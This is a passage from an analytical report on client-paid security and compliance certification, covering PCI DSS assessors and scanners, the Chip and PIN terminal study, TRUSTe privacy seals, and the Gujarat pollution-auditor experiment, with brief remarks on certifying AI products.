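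Every merchant needs the first two. Only merchants with more than six million card transactions a year must always have an audit, and those with fewer than one million need none. The most thorough questionnaire for merchants has 340 questions, and Rahaman and colleagues judged that a scanner could check the answers to only 31. For the rest, the bank largely has to trust the merchant, and the researchers found no direct legal penalty for untruthful answers.

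### Who pays after a breach

When thieves steal card numbers from an American shop, the banks that issued the cards refund fraudulent charges and send out new cards, and may then sue the shop to recover the cost. In late 2013 thieves took about 40 million card numbers from the retailer Target. According to IBTimes UK's *Card Security Firm Trustwave Denies Responsibility in Target Data Breach*, banks claimed in a lawsuit that total losses for all card issuers could exceed $1 billion.

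Card brands can also penalise merchants for breaking the standard. *Weak Enforcement and Low Compliance in PCI DSS* (Park and Hastings, 2025) cites industry estimates of penalties from $5,000 to $100,000 a month. Assessors risk much less because most of their contracts limit their liability, as a lawyer explained in the *Star Tribune*'s *Clean reviews preceded Target's data breach, and others* (2014). Banks sued over Target's breach and named Trustwave, the firm that had assessed Target, but one of the banks soon withdrew its claims.

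In Vaas (2007), *Security Experts*, the consultant Rich Mogull complained that the system pushed liability onto retailers and payment processors. He argued that the card companies could have made stolen numbers less useful by requiring PINs or replacing magnetic stripes with chips, but that they considered this too expensive. Later events support at least part of his argument. Verizon's *2017 Payment Security Report* (2017) credits chips with a large fall in counterfeit fraud, and explains that they began to make financial sense for American card issuers only after such fraud had risen sharply. Until then, merchants had to protect data that the industry's own technology made easy to exploit.

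The card brands' interests differ from those of the antivirus vendors in AMTSO, whose own products were tested. Fraud hurts the brands, so they have little reason to be lenient with merchants, and Rahaman and colleagues call the standard comprehensive. But the brands have a reason to prefer security measures that somebody else pays for, and they leave much of the checking to firms that compete for merchants' business.

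### A paperclip against a $25,000 threshold

In Britain the loss could fall on the cardholder. When customers reported fraud, banks often accused them of carelessness or even complicity. Shops bought terminals from a list the banks had approved, so the customers the terminals were meant to protect had no say in the choice.

For *Thinking inside the box*, Drimer, Murdoch and Anderson (2008) bought two Ingenico i3300 and two Dione Xtreme terminals, both widely used models, for under $20 each. They took one of each model apart and attacked the other. During a payment, the card sent the terminal a copy of its magnetic-stripe data and the terminal sent the card the customer's PIN, both unencrypted. A thief who recorded both could make a magnetic-stripe copy of the card and withdraw cash abroad. British banks had chosen cards that could not encrypt the PIN, which saved them perhaps $1 on each of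 70 million accounts.

The Ingenico terminal had a switch to detect anyone opening the case and a mesh of sensors to detect drilling, but a bent paperclip could reach the data line through the expansion card compartment at the back. For the Dione, the researchers drilled a 0.8-millimetre hole and pushed in a needle. They later tapped a terminal in a London shop for the BBC and captured a journalist's card details and PIN, with the consent of the journalist and the shop's owner.

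Both terminals had passed Visa's evaluation, which required a terminal to meet one of four conditions. Either defeating its tamper detection would cost more than $25,000, or planting a PIN-stealing bug would cost more than $25,000, take more than ten hours, or be detected. With practice, the researchers could attach their tap in minutes. They concluded that neither terminal met any of the conditions, though both protected the banks' cryptographic keys fairly well.

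The Ingenico had also passed an evaluation by APACS, the British banks' trade association. The version history in APACS (2003) shows that APACS and the company Logica wrote the test criteria and amended them after product developers reviewed them. The criteria required a terminal to detect or resist any tap between card and terminal. Drimer and colleagues doubted that a cheap, compact terminal could do this. They described, but did not build, a thin circuit board that a thief could hide inside the card slot. If they were right, a lab that applied the criteria strictly would have had to fail every cheap, compact terminal, including those from the manufacturers that paid it.

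### "Evaluated" but not "certified"

The researchers sent their findings to APACS, Visa, both manufacturers and the intelligence agency GCHQ in November 2007. APACS denied that the evaluations were defective and refused to withdraw the terminals. It argued that tampering was harder than the researchers described, that criminals had simpler methods, and that few British terminals had been compromised. The researchers replied that defendants in two criminal cases then under way were accused of stealing eight-figure sums. APACS may have been right that criminals had simpler methods, but that would not explain how the terminals had met a $25,000 threshold.

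The dispute then turned to the wording of the approval. APACS listed the Ingenico terminal as having passed an evaluation under the Common Criteria, an international system for checking product security in which government-backed bodies license laboratories and oversee certification. GCHQ, which ran the system in Britain, answered that the terminal had been "evaluated" but never "certified", so no official body had supervised the work. Reports on certified products must be public, but APACS had approved the terminal based on a secret report and would not name the laboratory or the country that had licensed it.

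GCHQ did not object to the word "evaluated", even though few shopkeepers could have known the difference between "evaluated" and "certified". Banking experts in at least one court case relied on a terminal being "certified". The University of Cambridge's *Cambridge researchers show that Chip & PIN machines are vulnerable to attack* (2008) says that GCHQ had approved the test criteria but knew nothing of the evaluation. Drimer, Murdoch and Anderson's *PIN Entry Device (PED) vulnerabilities* reports that APACS would not revoke its approval and that Visa had not answered the researchers' questions.

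Manufacturers chose and paid the laboratories, and Drimer and colleagues knew of no laboratory that had lost its licence for poor work. They proposed that the certification bodies pay $10,000 or $100,000, depending on the level of evaluation, to anyone who found a flaw in an evaluated product, so careless laboratories would cost the certification bodies money. The rewards would also have encouraged more outside testing. More than 200 types of terminal had been on sale in Europe, and Drimer and colleagues' study was the first open evaluation of any of them.

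### Six scans of a shop with 35 flaws

In 2019, Rahaman and colleagues tested the scanners on a working online shop they had built with 35 planted flaws. A remote scan should have been able to find 29 of them, but not the other six, such as storing card numbers unencrypted. The council's rules required a merchant to fix 26 of the 29 before passing.

The researchers obtained scans from six vendors, four of them approved by the council, for a total of $1,198 (two offered free trials). They had each vendor scan the shop with every flaw in place, fixed only what the vendor told them to fix, and repeated the scan until the shop passed. All six vendors certified the shop while it still had serious flaws.

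| Yearly price | Approved by the council? | Flaws detected, out of 29 | Flaws left in the certified shop |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2,190 | Yes | 21 | 7 |
| $250 | Yes | 16 | 15 |
| $2,995 | Yes | 17 | 18 |
| $495 | Yes | 17 | 18 |
| $236 | No | 16 | 20 |
| $804 | No | 7 | 25 |

Price was a poor guide to quality. The $2,995 and $495 services gave identical results because the cheaper vendor used the more expensive one's scanning system. Six scanners are too few to show whether the approved ones are generally better.

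None of the scanners detected that the shop sent login details unencrypted or that two login forms were open to SQL injection, though each scanner sent the site between roughly 24,000 and 147,000 requests. The researchers then ran four general website scanners on the flaws that the approved vendors had missed. The two commercial ones found nothing, and two open-source tools found one flaw each. Remote scanning is probably a weak way to find such flaws, regardless of who pays for it.

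That excuse does not apply to the flaws that scanners found and then ignored. All six detected that the shop's database accepted connections from the internet, which is grounds for failure under the council's guidelines, but only two required a fix. Overall, five of the six broke the guidelines by certifying the shop despite problems they had detected.

The approved vendors had all passed the council's test, so a test with planted flaws is not enough. A vendor knows when the council is testing it, and one that finds every planted flaw may still pass a paying customer with similar flaws. The council told the researchers that it regularly changes the test to stop vendors from gaming it, and that it warns or removes vendors after feedback from their customers. But a merchant that passed too easily has little reason to complain. The council could buy scans anonymously, as the researchers did.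 CREST would need to do something similar to find out how AI red teaming firms treat ordinary clients.

Merchants cannot use the results to choose a better scanner, because the researchers withheld the vendors' names. Some vendors' terms prohibited publishing benchmark results, much like the antivirus licences that NSS Labs complained about.

Rahaman and colleagues also ran 17 non-disruptive checks on 1,203 live websites that took card payments. They found at least one flaw on 94% of the sites. On 86%, they found at least one flaw that should have prevented certification, and on 43%, at least two such flaws. A manual review of 100 sites found only one false alarm.

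The 86% figure still needs to be read with care, because the most common serious flaw would take an attacker some work to exploit. That flaw, found on 760 sites, was loading scripts from elsewhere without checking that nobody had altered them. Fewer sites had flaws that were easier to exploit: 169 failed to encrypt sensitive traffic, and 112 ran a vulnerable version of a remote-access program. The researchers also assumed that most sites had passed a scan, because banks require it, but they could not confirm this, and some banks may never have read the reports.

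### Compliance rates that measure different things

Park and Hastings argue that compliance with PCI DSS is low because its penalties are weak. They compare the standard with HIPAA, the American health privacy law, and with the EU's NIS2 cybersecurity directive and GDPR data protection law. The table gives their estimates of the penalties for a company with Meta's annual revenue of $134.9 billion.

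| Regime | "Success rate" | What the rate measures | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCI DSS | 32% | Organisations in Verizon's data that met every requirement in 2022 | $1.2 million a year |
| HIPAA | 92% | An estimate based on the number of penalties | $8.4 million |
| NIS2 | 70% | EU states expected to have put the directive into national law by the end of 2025 | $2.7 billion |
| GDPR | 87% | An estimate based on the number of fines | $5.4 billion |

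These success rates are not comparable. For HIPAA, Park and Hastings divided 22 penalties by an estimated 2.5 to 3 million organisations, multiplied the result by 10,000 and subtracted it from one. The rate would have been 99% with a multiplier of 1,000 and about 20% with 100,000. A regulator that never punished anyone would score 100% under this method. The NIS2 figure counts governments that have passed a law, so it does not show whether any company obeys the law.

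The compliance figure for PCI DSS is easy to misread because Verizon's 2017 report counted only companies that had already passed an assessment, and checked whether they still met every requirement at an interim review. Verizon's rate fell from 43.4% in 2020 to 14.3% in 2023, though Park and Hastings treat the last drop as temporary because companies were preparing for a new version of the standard. These rates cannot support the claim that larger penalties improve compliance.

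The comparison of penalties is more useful, although it leaves out lawsuits by banks. Park and Hastings's point about enforcement is also more useful, and it does not depend on the success rates. They note that an acquiring bank that punishes a merchant may lose it as a customer, and they recommend an independent authority that would monitor merchants and publish their compliance status.

### The claim that no compliant company was breached

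Target told the Senate Judiciary Committee that Trustwave had certified it as compliant on 20 September 2013. Weeks later, malware on Target's network began collecting card data. According to the *Star Tribune*, Trustwave had also passed two payment processors that were breached in 2008. It passed Heartland about two months before thieves began taking nearly 130 million records, and RBS WorldPay about three months before its breach. Trustwave had carried out thousands of audits, and most were not followed by any known problem. People outside the industry could not tell whether its clients had more breaches than other assessors' clients, because Visa and Mastercard kept the lists of merchants and their assessors secret.

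In March 2009 Ellen Richey, Visa's chief enterprise risk officer, gave the industry's standard reply, that "no compromised entity has yet been found to be in compliance" at the time of its breach (CU Times, 2009). Computerworld reported that Visa had just removed Heartland and RBS WorldPay from its list of compliant companies. Heartland was back on the list by May (Dissent, 2009, *Heartland Payment Systems Returns to Visa's List of PCI DSS Validated Service Providers*).

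This claim can sometimes be tested. The standard bans storing the data from a card's magnetic stripe. CardSystems, a processor that suffered a large breach by 2005, admitted storing this data. The violation made the theft possible, and anyone could have established it without knowing about the theft.

In other cases the claim is true almost by definition. *Data Breach Findings and Mitigation Actions for the Payment System* (Jones and Chan, 2015), a presentation for Visa, matches common findings from breaches to requirements of the standard. One requirement limits access to people whose jobs require it. A thief who reaches card data has almost always got past some limit on access, so an investigator can nearly always find a requirement that was not fully met. If a successful theft counts as proof of non-compliance, no breach can be evidence against the standard. Target told investors to expect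 a finding of non-compliance, because breached companies almost always receive one.

KrebsOnSecurity (2015) obtained a confidential report by Verizon, which Target had hired days after the breach. Verizon found that an attacker inside the network could reach every cash register in every store. This was a serious weakness, but it does not by itself prove that Target broke the standard, because Jones and Chan list separating card systems from the rest of the network as "strongly recommended".

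Whether a run of non-compliant victims means anything also depends on how many other companies comply. Let $c$ be the share of all assessed companies that are fully compliant on a given day. If compliance made no difference to the risk of a breach, the chance that $n$ breached companies would all be non-compliant is

$$(1-c)^n.$$

Verizon found in 2017 that no company it investigated after a card breach had been fully compliant. At interim reviews in 2016, 55.4% of previously validated companies were fully compliant. At that rate, if breaches were unrelated to compliance, five breached companies in a row would all be non-compliant less than 2% of the time. But Verizon's figures imply a compliance rate of only about 11% in 2012, and at that rate even ten in a row would all be non-compliant about 31% of the time. Compliance may have been just as rare in 2009, when Richey made the claim.

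This calculation assumes investigators look equally hard at every company, which they don't. A forensic team knows somebody got in and searches until it finds out how, whereas an ordinary assessor has no known breach to trace. A fairer test would have investigators examine breached and unbreached companies without knowing which was which. Independent investigators would help too, since Verizon also sells compliance assessments and a card brand can fine a merchant whose non-compliance led to a breach.

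Even if the claim is true, it supports the standard but not the certificate. A bank relying on Target's certificate needed to know whether Target was secure in November. If Target was not compliant by then, either Trustwave had made a mistake or the certificate had gone out of date within weeks.

### Evidence that the standard reduces fraud

Park and Hastings write that studies have shown PCI DSS to reduce card fraud, but they cite only a master's thesis and a book chapter about a framework for implementing the standard. It is hard to tell the standard's effect from national fraud figures because other defences arrived in the same years. Chip cards reduced counterfeiting and pushed criminals towards online fraud. Verizon links a one-third fall in online fraud in Britain between 2007 and 2015 to screening tools and an extra identity check for online payments.

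Data on breaches are more encouraging. Jones and Chan reported that none of the small American merchants in Visa's forensic reports had completed validation before their breaches. This would be strong evidence that validation helps if many small merchants had been validated at the time, but their presentation does not give the share. Merchants that complete validation may also be more careful in other ways.

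The experiment with the flawed shop is the best direct evidence that the checks do some good. Even the weakest scanner made the researchers fix three flaws, including a database with no password, and the strongest made them fix 21. Mogull, a critic of the system, conceded in 2007 that it was improving security. Big retailers had begun encrypting card data in their stores for the first time. This evidence doesn't measure how much fraud the standard prevents, but it suggests that the standard probably prevents some.

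### How the checks became narrower than the standard

PCI DSS requires companies to protect card data all the time, but an assessment shows only whether they did so when the assessor looked. Jones and Chan found that most of the large American merchants that suffered breaches had completed validation, but their systems no longer matched what the assessor had seen. Verizon described companies that took a "fire and forget" approach, installing security measures without testing whether they kept working. An AI developer can replace the model behind a chatbot overnight, so a certificate for the chatbot might go out of date even faster.

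Checks can also leave out important systems. Heartland's chief executive, Bob Carr, told the *Star Tribune* that Trustwave's assessors had overlooked one of the company's data centres, though he did not think a correct assessment would have stopped the breach. In Britain, UK Finance guidance (2024) requires a terminal to pass a Common Criteria evaluation with a payment application installed, but allows the supplier to load a different application before the terminal reaches a shop. The terminal's evaluation does not cover the replacement, although applications can be certified separately.

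Competition then rewards the cheapest check that a bank will accept. Jeremiah Grossman, whose company WhiteHat Security was an approved scanning vendor, told Vaas that when customers wanted to argue about the severity of flaws because they needed to pass, WhiteHat sent them to another vendor that it thought would pass them more easily. Grossman had a commercial interest in portraying rivals as lax, but the scans bought in 2019 support his complaint. The problem extended to assessors. A former Trustwave assessor told the *Star Tribune* that an employee on $100,000 a year could earn another $30,000 to $50,000 by completing as many assessments as possible.

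Many assessors also sell products that fix the problems they find, which gives them a reason to report more flaws. Mogull called this a huge conflict of interest and pointed out that American financial regulators restrict auditors from consulting for the companies they audit. The council's general manager, Bob Russo, replied that merchants were free to buy the remedy elsewhere, and that assessors had to suggest a type of product instead of recommending only their own. The incentive to sell remedies can also work together with the incentive to be lenient with a paying client. Industry veterans told the *Star Tribune* that Trustwave sold cheap, quick audits in the hope of selling the same clients more lucrative services later. It takes an experiment, such as the one researchers ran with pollution auditors in Gujarat, to separate the effect of who pays from everything else that makes an assessor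 lenient.

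## TRUSTe: a privacy seal paid for by the websites it certified

Websites can choose whether to carry a privacy seal, whereas merchants who accept cards must prove that they comply with the card industry's standard. A seal's value therefore depends on which sites apply for it as well as on how strictly the certifier checks them. TRUSTe, which launched in 1997, had the best-known privacy seal. The economist Benjamin Edelman later found that sites with the seal were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as other popular sites.

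### A non-profit with corporate sponsors

The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, and CommerceNet, an industry consortium, founded TRUSTe as a non-profit. *Microsoft Becomes TRUSTe Sponsor and Licensee* (Nicholls, 1998) lists AOL, AT&T, IBM, Microsoft and Oracle among its sponsors in June 1998. Websites also paid a licence fee of $249 to $4,999, depending on their owner's revenue. By 2008 the fee ranged from $500 to $25,000, according to *Trustmark Schemes Struggle to Protect Privacy* (Connolly, 2008). By then, TRUSTe's board had included directors from AOL, Microsoft and RealNetworks, all of which held the seal.

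Seals also helped the industry argue against regulation. In July 1999 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, told Congress that an online privacy law was "not appropriate at this time". Its report, *Self-Regulation and Privacy Online* (Landesberg and Mazzarella, 1999), called the new seal programmes encouraging but acknowledged that few sites had joined and that it was too early to judge how well they worked.

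### What the seal meant

TRUSTe first planned three icons to show whether a site's privacy policy was good, adequate or bad. No site wanted to advertise a bad policy, so TRUSTe settled on a single seal. According to an early description that Connolly quotes, the seal meant only that a site had a privacy policy and, as far as TRUSTe knew, had not broken it. A site could therefore pass visitors' e-mail addresses to advertisers and keep the seal if its policy said it would do so.

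From December 1998 TRUSTe also set minimum requirements, such as giving visitors notice and choice, but the scheme still centred on each site's own promises. Fran Maier, TRUSTe's president, said in Xconomy's *The VeriSign of Privacy?* (2011), "We hold the companies to whatever promises they have made."

TRUSTe also interpreted those promises narrowly. In 1999 critics discovered that RealNetworks' music player was secretly reporting what its users listened to. TRUSTe declined to investigate because the player was software and the seal covered only the website. It gave a similar reason for not acting when Microsoft's software sent hardware identifiers to Microsoft without users' agreement. Connolly suspected that TRUSTe was protecting its sponsors. The scope rule would have excused a small member too, so these cases don't prove favouritism. But few visitors to either site could have guessed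 that the seal didn't cover the software offered there.

TRUSTe (2007) reported that in the 2005 financial year it ran 592 automated scans of members' sites, 294 of which ended in failure or probation. The most common fault was a seal that did not link properly to TRUSTe's verification page. It also reported that it received 2,613 complaints, escalated none to a full investigation and expelled one company. Many of the complaints were about matters such as closing an account, where the company may not have broken any promise. In the same year TRUSTe took action over 3,018 misuses of its trademark. Fake seals do harm consumers, but TRUSTe put far more effort into policing its logo than into disciplining the companies that paid for it.

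### Edelman's comparison

Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, used safety ratings from the company SiteAdvisor to measure websites' behavior independently of the sites and TRUSTe. SiteAdvisor's software gave each sign-up form a new e-mail address and counted the messages that arrived. It also used virtual computers to install the programs that sites offered and scan for spyware. Edelman applied the ratings to the more than 500,000 sites most popular among customers of a large American internet provider.

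| | Sites | Rated untrustworthy | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| With TRUSTe's seal | 924 | 50 | 5.4% |
| Without TRUSTe's seal | 528,457 | 13,148 | 2.5% |
| With BBBOnLine's privacy seal | 287 | 3 | 1.0% |

If the sites with TRUSTe's seal had been typical, about 23 of them would have been untrustworthy instead of 50. The gap remained after Edelman controlled for a site's popularity and for whether its address ended in .com or .org.

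TRUSTe's members still did worse when Edelman repeated the comparison using only sites that offered downloads or e-mail sign-up forms, and the difference was still statistically significant. Edelman excluded simpler sites because a page of plain text cannot send spam or install spyware, so TRUSTe's members might have failed more often simply because they ran complex sites.

The share of untrustworthy sites among TRUSTe's members also rose over time, from none of 28 in January 1998 to 1.8% in January 2000 and 3.4% in January 2006. This fits a scheme that began with reputable companies and later attracted sites that wanted to benefit from their reputation. This evidence is weaker than the main comparison because Edelman had to assume that a site with a bad rating at the time of the study had always behaved badly. The 2006 figure is below 5.4%, probably because it includes members outside the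 internet provider's list.

### TRUSTe's reply

Edelman disclosed in the study that he sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board. The role gave him some reason to favour SiteAdvisor's ratings over TRUSTe's, though it would not explain why BBBOnLine did better under the same ratings.

TRUSTe (2006) responded to an earlier version of the study. It pointed out that SiteAdvisor was not an authority on privacy, that 12% of applicants did not earn the seal, and that every site that did had to change something first. TRUSTe also conceded that it would "err on the side of rating companies as trustworthy", while SiteAdvisor sometimes erred the other way.

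The point about SiteAdvisor is partly right. A site that discloses that it will send hundreds of e-mails a week, and then does so, has kept its promise. One of Edelman's examples, Maxmoolah, offered "free" gifts under a policy that allowed it to share addresses, and signing up led to 485 e-mails a week. SiteAdvisor tested sites against what visitors probably thought the seal meant, which was more than TRUSTe had promised.

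TRUSTe also had trouble enforcing the narrower promise. In 2004 it investigated Gratis Internet, which ran a site offering free iPods, and found no breach of the company's privacy policy. Gratis turned out to have sold the details of 7.2 million users, which the policy forbade. TRUSTe expelled the company in February 2005.

Edelman had named four certified sites. TRUSTe answered that two had since left the programme, that a database error had put a third on its list, and that the fourth would have to submit its software to a new certification scheme. Edelman replied in *Certifications and Site Trustworthiness* that Maxmoolah had held the seal for at least 13 months. Direct Revenue, whose advertising software was known for installing itself without consent, had held it for at least eight. Carolyn Hodge, commenting for TRUSTe, wrote that some companies were no longer in the programme because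 Edelman had pointed them out. That was to TRUSTe's credit, but it also meant that an outsider had found problems that TRUSTe's own monitoring missed.

A later study, Listokin's *Industry Self-Regulation of Consumer Data Privacy and Security* (2015), reached a more cautious conclusion. It compared certified and uncertified sites among the 10,000 busiest, using an index of trustworthiness and a record of data breaches. Before matching, certified sites scored higher on trustworthiness but were also more likely to have had a breach, largely because they were bigger. After matching them with similar uncertified sites, Listokin found no evidence that the seal improved privacy or security and some evidence that certified sites did worse. This apparent harm depended on the measure used, and the available measures of privacy barely agreed with one another. Google partly funded the research.

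### How a seal can attract the wrong sites

Adverse selection can arise because a famous shop that customers already trust gains little from a seal, while a site that plans to sell its visitors' addresses may gain a lot.

Here is an example with invented numbers. Suppose there are 1,000 honest websites and 50 dishonest ones, and 10% of the honest sites and 40% of the dishonest ones apply for a seal. The certifier receives applications from 100 honest sites and 20 dishonest ones. It never rejects an honest site.

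| Invented example | Honest sites | Dishonest sites | Dishonest share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All websites | 1,000 | 50 | 4.8% |
| Certified, if every applicant passes | 100 | 20 | 16.7% |
| Certified, if 75% of dishonest applicants fail | 100 | 5 | 4.8% |
| Certified, if 90% of dishonest applicants fail | 100 | 2 | 2.0% |

If every applicant passes, a visitor who trusts the seal is more than three times as likely to land on a dishonest site as one who picks a site at random. If the certifier rejects 90% of the dishonest applicants from the same pool, the seal becomes a useful guide.

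The break-even point is fairly demanding. Let $a_h$ be the share of honest sites that apply, $a_d$ the share of dishonest sites that apply, and $r$ the share of dishonest applicants that the certifier rejects. The seal is good news about a site only if honest sites are likelier than dishonest ones to end up with it, which requires

$$r > 1-\frac{a_h}{a_d}.$$

In the example, the seal should reassure visitors only if the certifier catches more than 75% of dishonest applicants. If it catches less than 75%, a rational visitor should treat the seal as a warning.

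The example also shows why TRUSTe's 12% rejection rate was a weak defence. If the certifier turned away 14 of its 120 applicants, about 12%, and all 14 were dishonest, it would still certify six dishonest sites. These would make up 5.7% of certified sites, a higher proportion than on the web as a whole. TRUSTe's real applicants may have been more or less honest than those in the example. Visitors would need to know what share of dishonest applicants TRUSTe rejected, which it did not publish and may not have known.

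Edelman suggested that a worthless seal can go on profiting from the reputation its first members earned, because some users are slow to learn to ignore it and others never do. If all visitors learned, sites would stop paying and the seal should eventually disappear. A 2003 experiment that Connolly describes supports Edelman's suggestion. Consumers were asked about real seals and a fake one made from clip art, and 15% recognised the fake as legitimate, while only 8% recognised WebTrust, a real seal backed by quarterly audits.

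### BBBOnLine's stricter checks

BBBOnLine, a subsidiary of the Council of Better Business Bureaus, also charged the sites it certified, so the fees alone cannot explain why TRUSTe's members did worse. The clearest difference was how the two programs checked applicants. BBBOnLine required them to belong to a local Better Business Bureau, have a satisfactory record of handling complaints, and meet about three dozen rules on their privacy policy and practices. TRUSTe relied mainly on applicants' descriptions of themselves.

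The evidence for BBBOnLine is weak, though, and Edelman's result was not statistically significant. At the rate for other sites, about seven of BBBOnLine's 287 members would have been untrustworthy, and chance alone would produce three or fewer about 7% of the time. BBBOnLine may also have yielded to a client at least once. Connolly cites an analysis from 2000 which found that it had withdrawn a decision against eBay after eBay apparently threatened to leave.

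BBBOnLine's strict checking was also slow. It had a backlog of applications and never certified more than about 700 sites, while TRUSTe had more than 2,000 members. BBBOnLine closed its privacy seal in July 2008. Edelman thought low membership was the likely reason, which would mean the market favoured the certifier that asked less of its clients.

### A for-profit company and the FTC

TRUSTe became a for-profit company in the same month. Maier told Xconomy that licensing revenue had grown from $1 million in 2001 to $5 million in 2006 but was never enough to hire the engineers needed to automate the work. The board was sceptical and agreed only after Maier threatened to resign. TRUSTe then raised $10 million from the investors Accel and Baseline. Accel also owned part of Facebook, which held the seal.

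The FTC's *In the Matter of True Ultimate Standards Everywhere, Inc*, a complaint against TRUSTe under its legal name, alleged that on more than 1,000 occasions between 2006 and January 2013 the company skipped the annual review it promised for every member. The missed reviews began while TRUSTe was a non-profit and continued for more than four years after the investors arrived, though their money could have paid for better checks. Edelman's data also come from the non-profit years. Non-profit status evidently did not keep the seal reliable, which matters because OWASP and CREST are non-profits too.

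Chris Babel, TRUSTe's chief executive, told Bailey (2014, *Feds say Web privacy firm deceived consumers*) that the skipped reviews involved clients with multi-year contracts, and that TRUSTe had reviewed "the vast majority" of them every other year. According to the law firm Winston & Strawn, TRUSTe estimated that the missed reviews came to less than 10% of its recertifications in the period. Even if that is right, visitors could not tell which sites had gone without a review.

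The second charge concerned TRUSTe's claim to be a non-profit. Before July 2008, TRUSTe required members to call it an "independent, non-profit organization" in their privacy policies. It asked them to change the wording when it became a for-profit company, but until as late as autumn 2013 it kept recertifying some members that hadn't. Any reviewer who read those policies should have noticed the false statement.

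The commissioners agreed on the first charge but not the second. In the FTC's *True Ultimate Standards Everywhere, Inc., Doing Business as TRUSTe, Inc* (2014), the majority argued that TRUSTe could have withheld the seal until members corrected the sentence. Commissioner Maureen Ohlhausen replied that the wording had been true when TRUSTe supplied it, so TRUSTe had at most helped its clients mislead people.

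TRUSTe settled in November 2014 for $200,000, without admitting or denying the allegations. The payment came to less than $200 for each missed review, while the cheapest seal had cost $500 a year in 2008. The FTC's final order, which runs until at least 2035, bars TRUSTe from misstating how it reviews companies, how often, or how independent it is. It also requires ten years of sworn reports on the seal for children's websites. Consumer and children's groups had asked for stronger sanctions, according to the Center for Digital Democracy's *Consumer, Children’s, and Privacy Groups Challenge Federal Trade Commission’s Proposed Settlement*.

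In 2017 TRUSTe settled with New York's attorney general over allegations that it had not properly checked whether sites certified under its children's seal let other companies track children (Millar and Marshall, *FTC Seeks Comments on Proposed Changes to TRUSTE’s COPPA Safe Harbor Program*).

### From privacy seals to AI badges

The TRUSTe seal now appears on AI products. TrustArc, which runs the seal, launched a Responsible AI Certification in March 2024 (TrustArc, 2024). A client goes through an assessment, receives a list of gaps and advice on closing them, then gets the seal and a letter of attestation, with a review every year. *Responsible AI Certification* lists "Safe" and "Secure and Resilient" among the criteria, but the steps it describes do not include attacking the system.

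Adverse selection could affect any voluntary badge of this kind. A well-known AI developer can sell its products without one, while an unknown vendor may need it to be considered at all. A badge that identified the many good unknown vendors would be valuable, but vendors with weak products have the same reason to apply, so the badge's value depends on how well the certifier can tell them apart. If a regulator made certification compulsory, weak vendors would no longer be overrepresented among applicants, though a certifier could still be too lenient with them.

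Business buyers can check more than the shoppers who glanced at TRUSTe's logo. A retailer choosing a chatbot can ask for the full report and see whether the testers tried the e-mail route. If buyers routinely did this, a badge would do little for a weak product, and fewer vendors of weak products would pay for one. This depends on the certifier writing a detailed report and on somebody reading it. A purchasing department that only needs to tick a box is in much the same position as the shopper, even if it receives a letter of attestation, because the letter contains little more information than a logo.

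The retailer's own customers will also see only the logo, if they see anything. They are unlikely to tell a certificate from a sponsor's badge, such as the ones OWASP's sponsors receive without any test. TRUSTe told users in its terms not to rely on its certifications, so it risked little when a certified site cheated them. By contrast, an insurer behind a certificate for AI agents could lose money on an undeserved one.

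AI badges will be harder for outsiders to check than TRUSTe's seal was. SiteAdvisor's software could visit any public website without asking permission. To repeat Edelman's comparison for AI products, researchers would need access to certified and uncertified systems, including the tools and data behind the chat window, and permission to attack those systems.

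## Pollution auditors in Gujarat: an experiment on who pays the auditor

A randomised experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat tested client-paid auditing of industrial pollution, whereas the certification cases offer only observation. TRUSTe and the stricter BBBOnLine both charged the websites they certified, and nobody could compare the same certifier's work with and without its clients' money. The Gujarat experiment came much closer to that comparison. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes how the researchers changed the auditing arrangement for about half of 473 industrial plants, picked at random, and checked the auditors' figures against independent measurements.

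### Audits that cost less than the measurements

Since 1996, Gujarat had required plants with high pollution potential to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor, who was supposed to visit in three seasons, measure air and water pollution, and report to the plant and the state regulator. A plant that submitted no audit risked closure and the loss of its water and electricity.

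The rules included safeguards. Auditors had to renew their certification every two years, could not audit the same plant more than three years in a row, and could lose their certification for a false report. But the regulator thought the reports were too inaccurate to use and gave them little more than a formal review.

Audit prices suggested that the regulator was right. Plants that hired their own auditors reported paying about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) on average, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type of plant in the study, cost about 40,000. Auditors and plants told the researchers that a report could cost as little as 10,000. At that price, an auditor could hardly have taken all the required samples.

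### What changed for half the plants

The experiment covered the eligible plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat, Gujarat's two largest cities, for the 2009 and 2010 audits. The control group of 240 plants went on hiring their own auditors. For the other 233, the researchers and the regulator introduced four changes:

- The researchers randomly assigned each plant an auditor, whom it had to use.
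- The auditor received a fixed 45,000 rupees from a central pool of money raised for the study, whatever the report said.
- Staff from engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew the odds of a check, but the visits were unannounced.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeat measurements. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

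Late in the second year, the colleges also made unannounced measurements at a sample of control plants. The researchers could then compare reported and actual pollution in both groups.

### Readings just under the limit

The clearest results are for soot and dust from boiler chimneys, which had a legal limit of 150 milligrams per cubic metre. In the control group, auditors reported only 7% of plants above the limit, but 59% were above it in the repeat measurements. The table also shows how many readings fell just under the limit. The figures for all pollutants are approximate because most are sums of the study's regression estimates.

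| | Plants that hired their own auditors | Plants in the reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Soot and dust at 75–100% of the limit, according to auditors | 73% | 39% |
| Soot and dust at 75–100% of the limit, according to repeat measurements | 19% | 14% |
| All pollutants within the limit, according to auditors | 85% | 67% |
| All pollutants within the limit, according to repeat measurements | 56% | 62% |

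Duflo and colleagues conclude that auditors often made up figures that showed compliance without looking suspiciously good. The auditors' readings clustered just under the limit, but the repeat measurements did not. If the cluster had an innocent cause, such as plants cleaning up only as much as the law required or a friendly regulator setting the limit where most plants could meet it, the repeat measurements would have clustered there too.

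Across all pollutants, 44% of the control group's readings were actually over the limit, but auditors reported only about 15% as over. The reform cut this gap from 29 percentage points to about five, a fall of roughly 80%, so some false reporting continued even under random checks.

In the second year, 15 audit firms worked in both groups at once, and firms like these were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant in the reformed system. This suggests that more honest auditors did not simply replace dishonest ones. The evidence is weaker when the researchers compare the same firm's readings with the repeat measurements, because that sample was small and chance could explain the difference.

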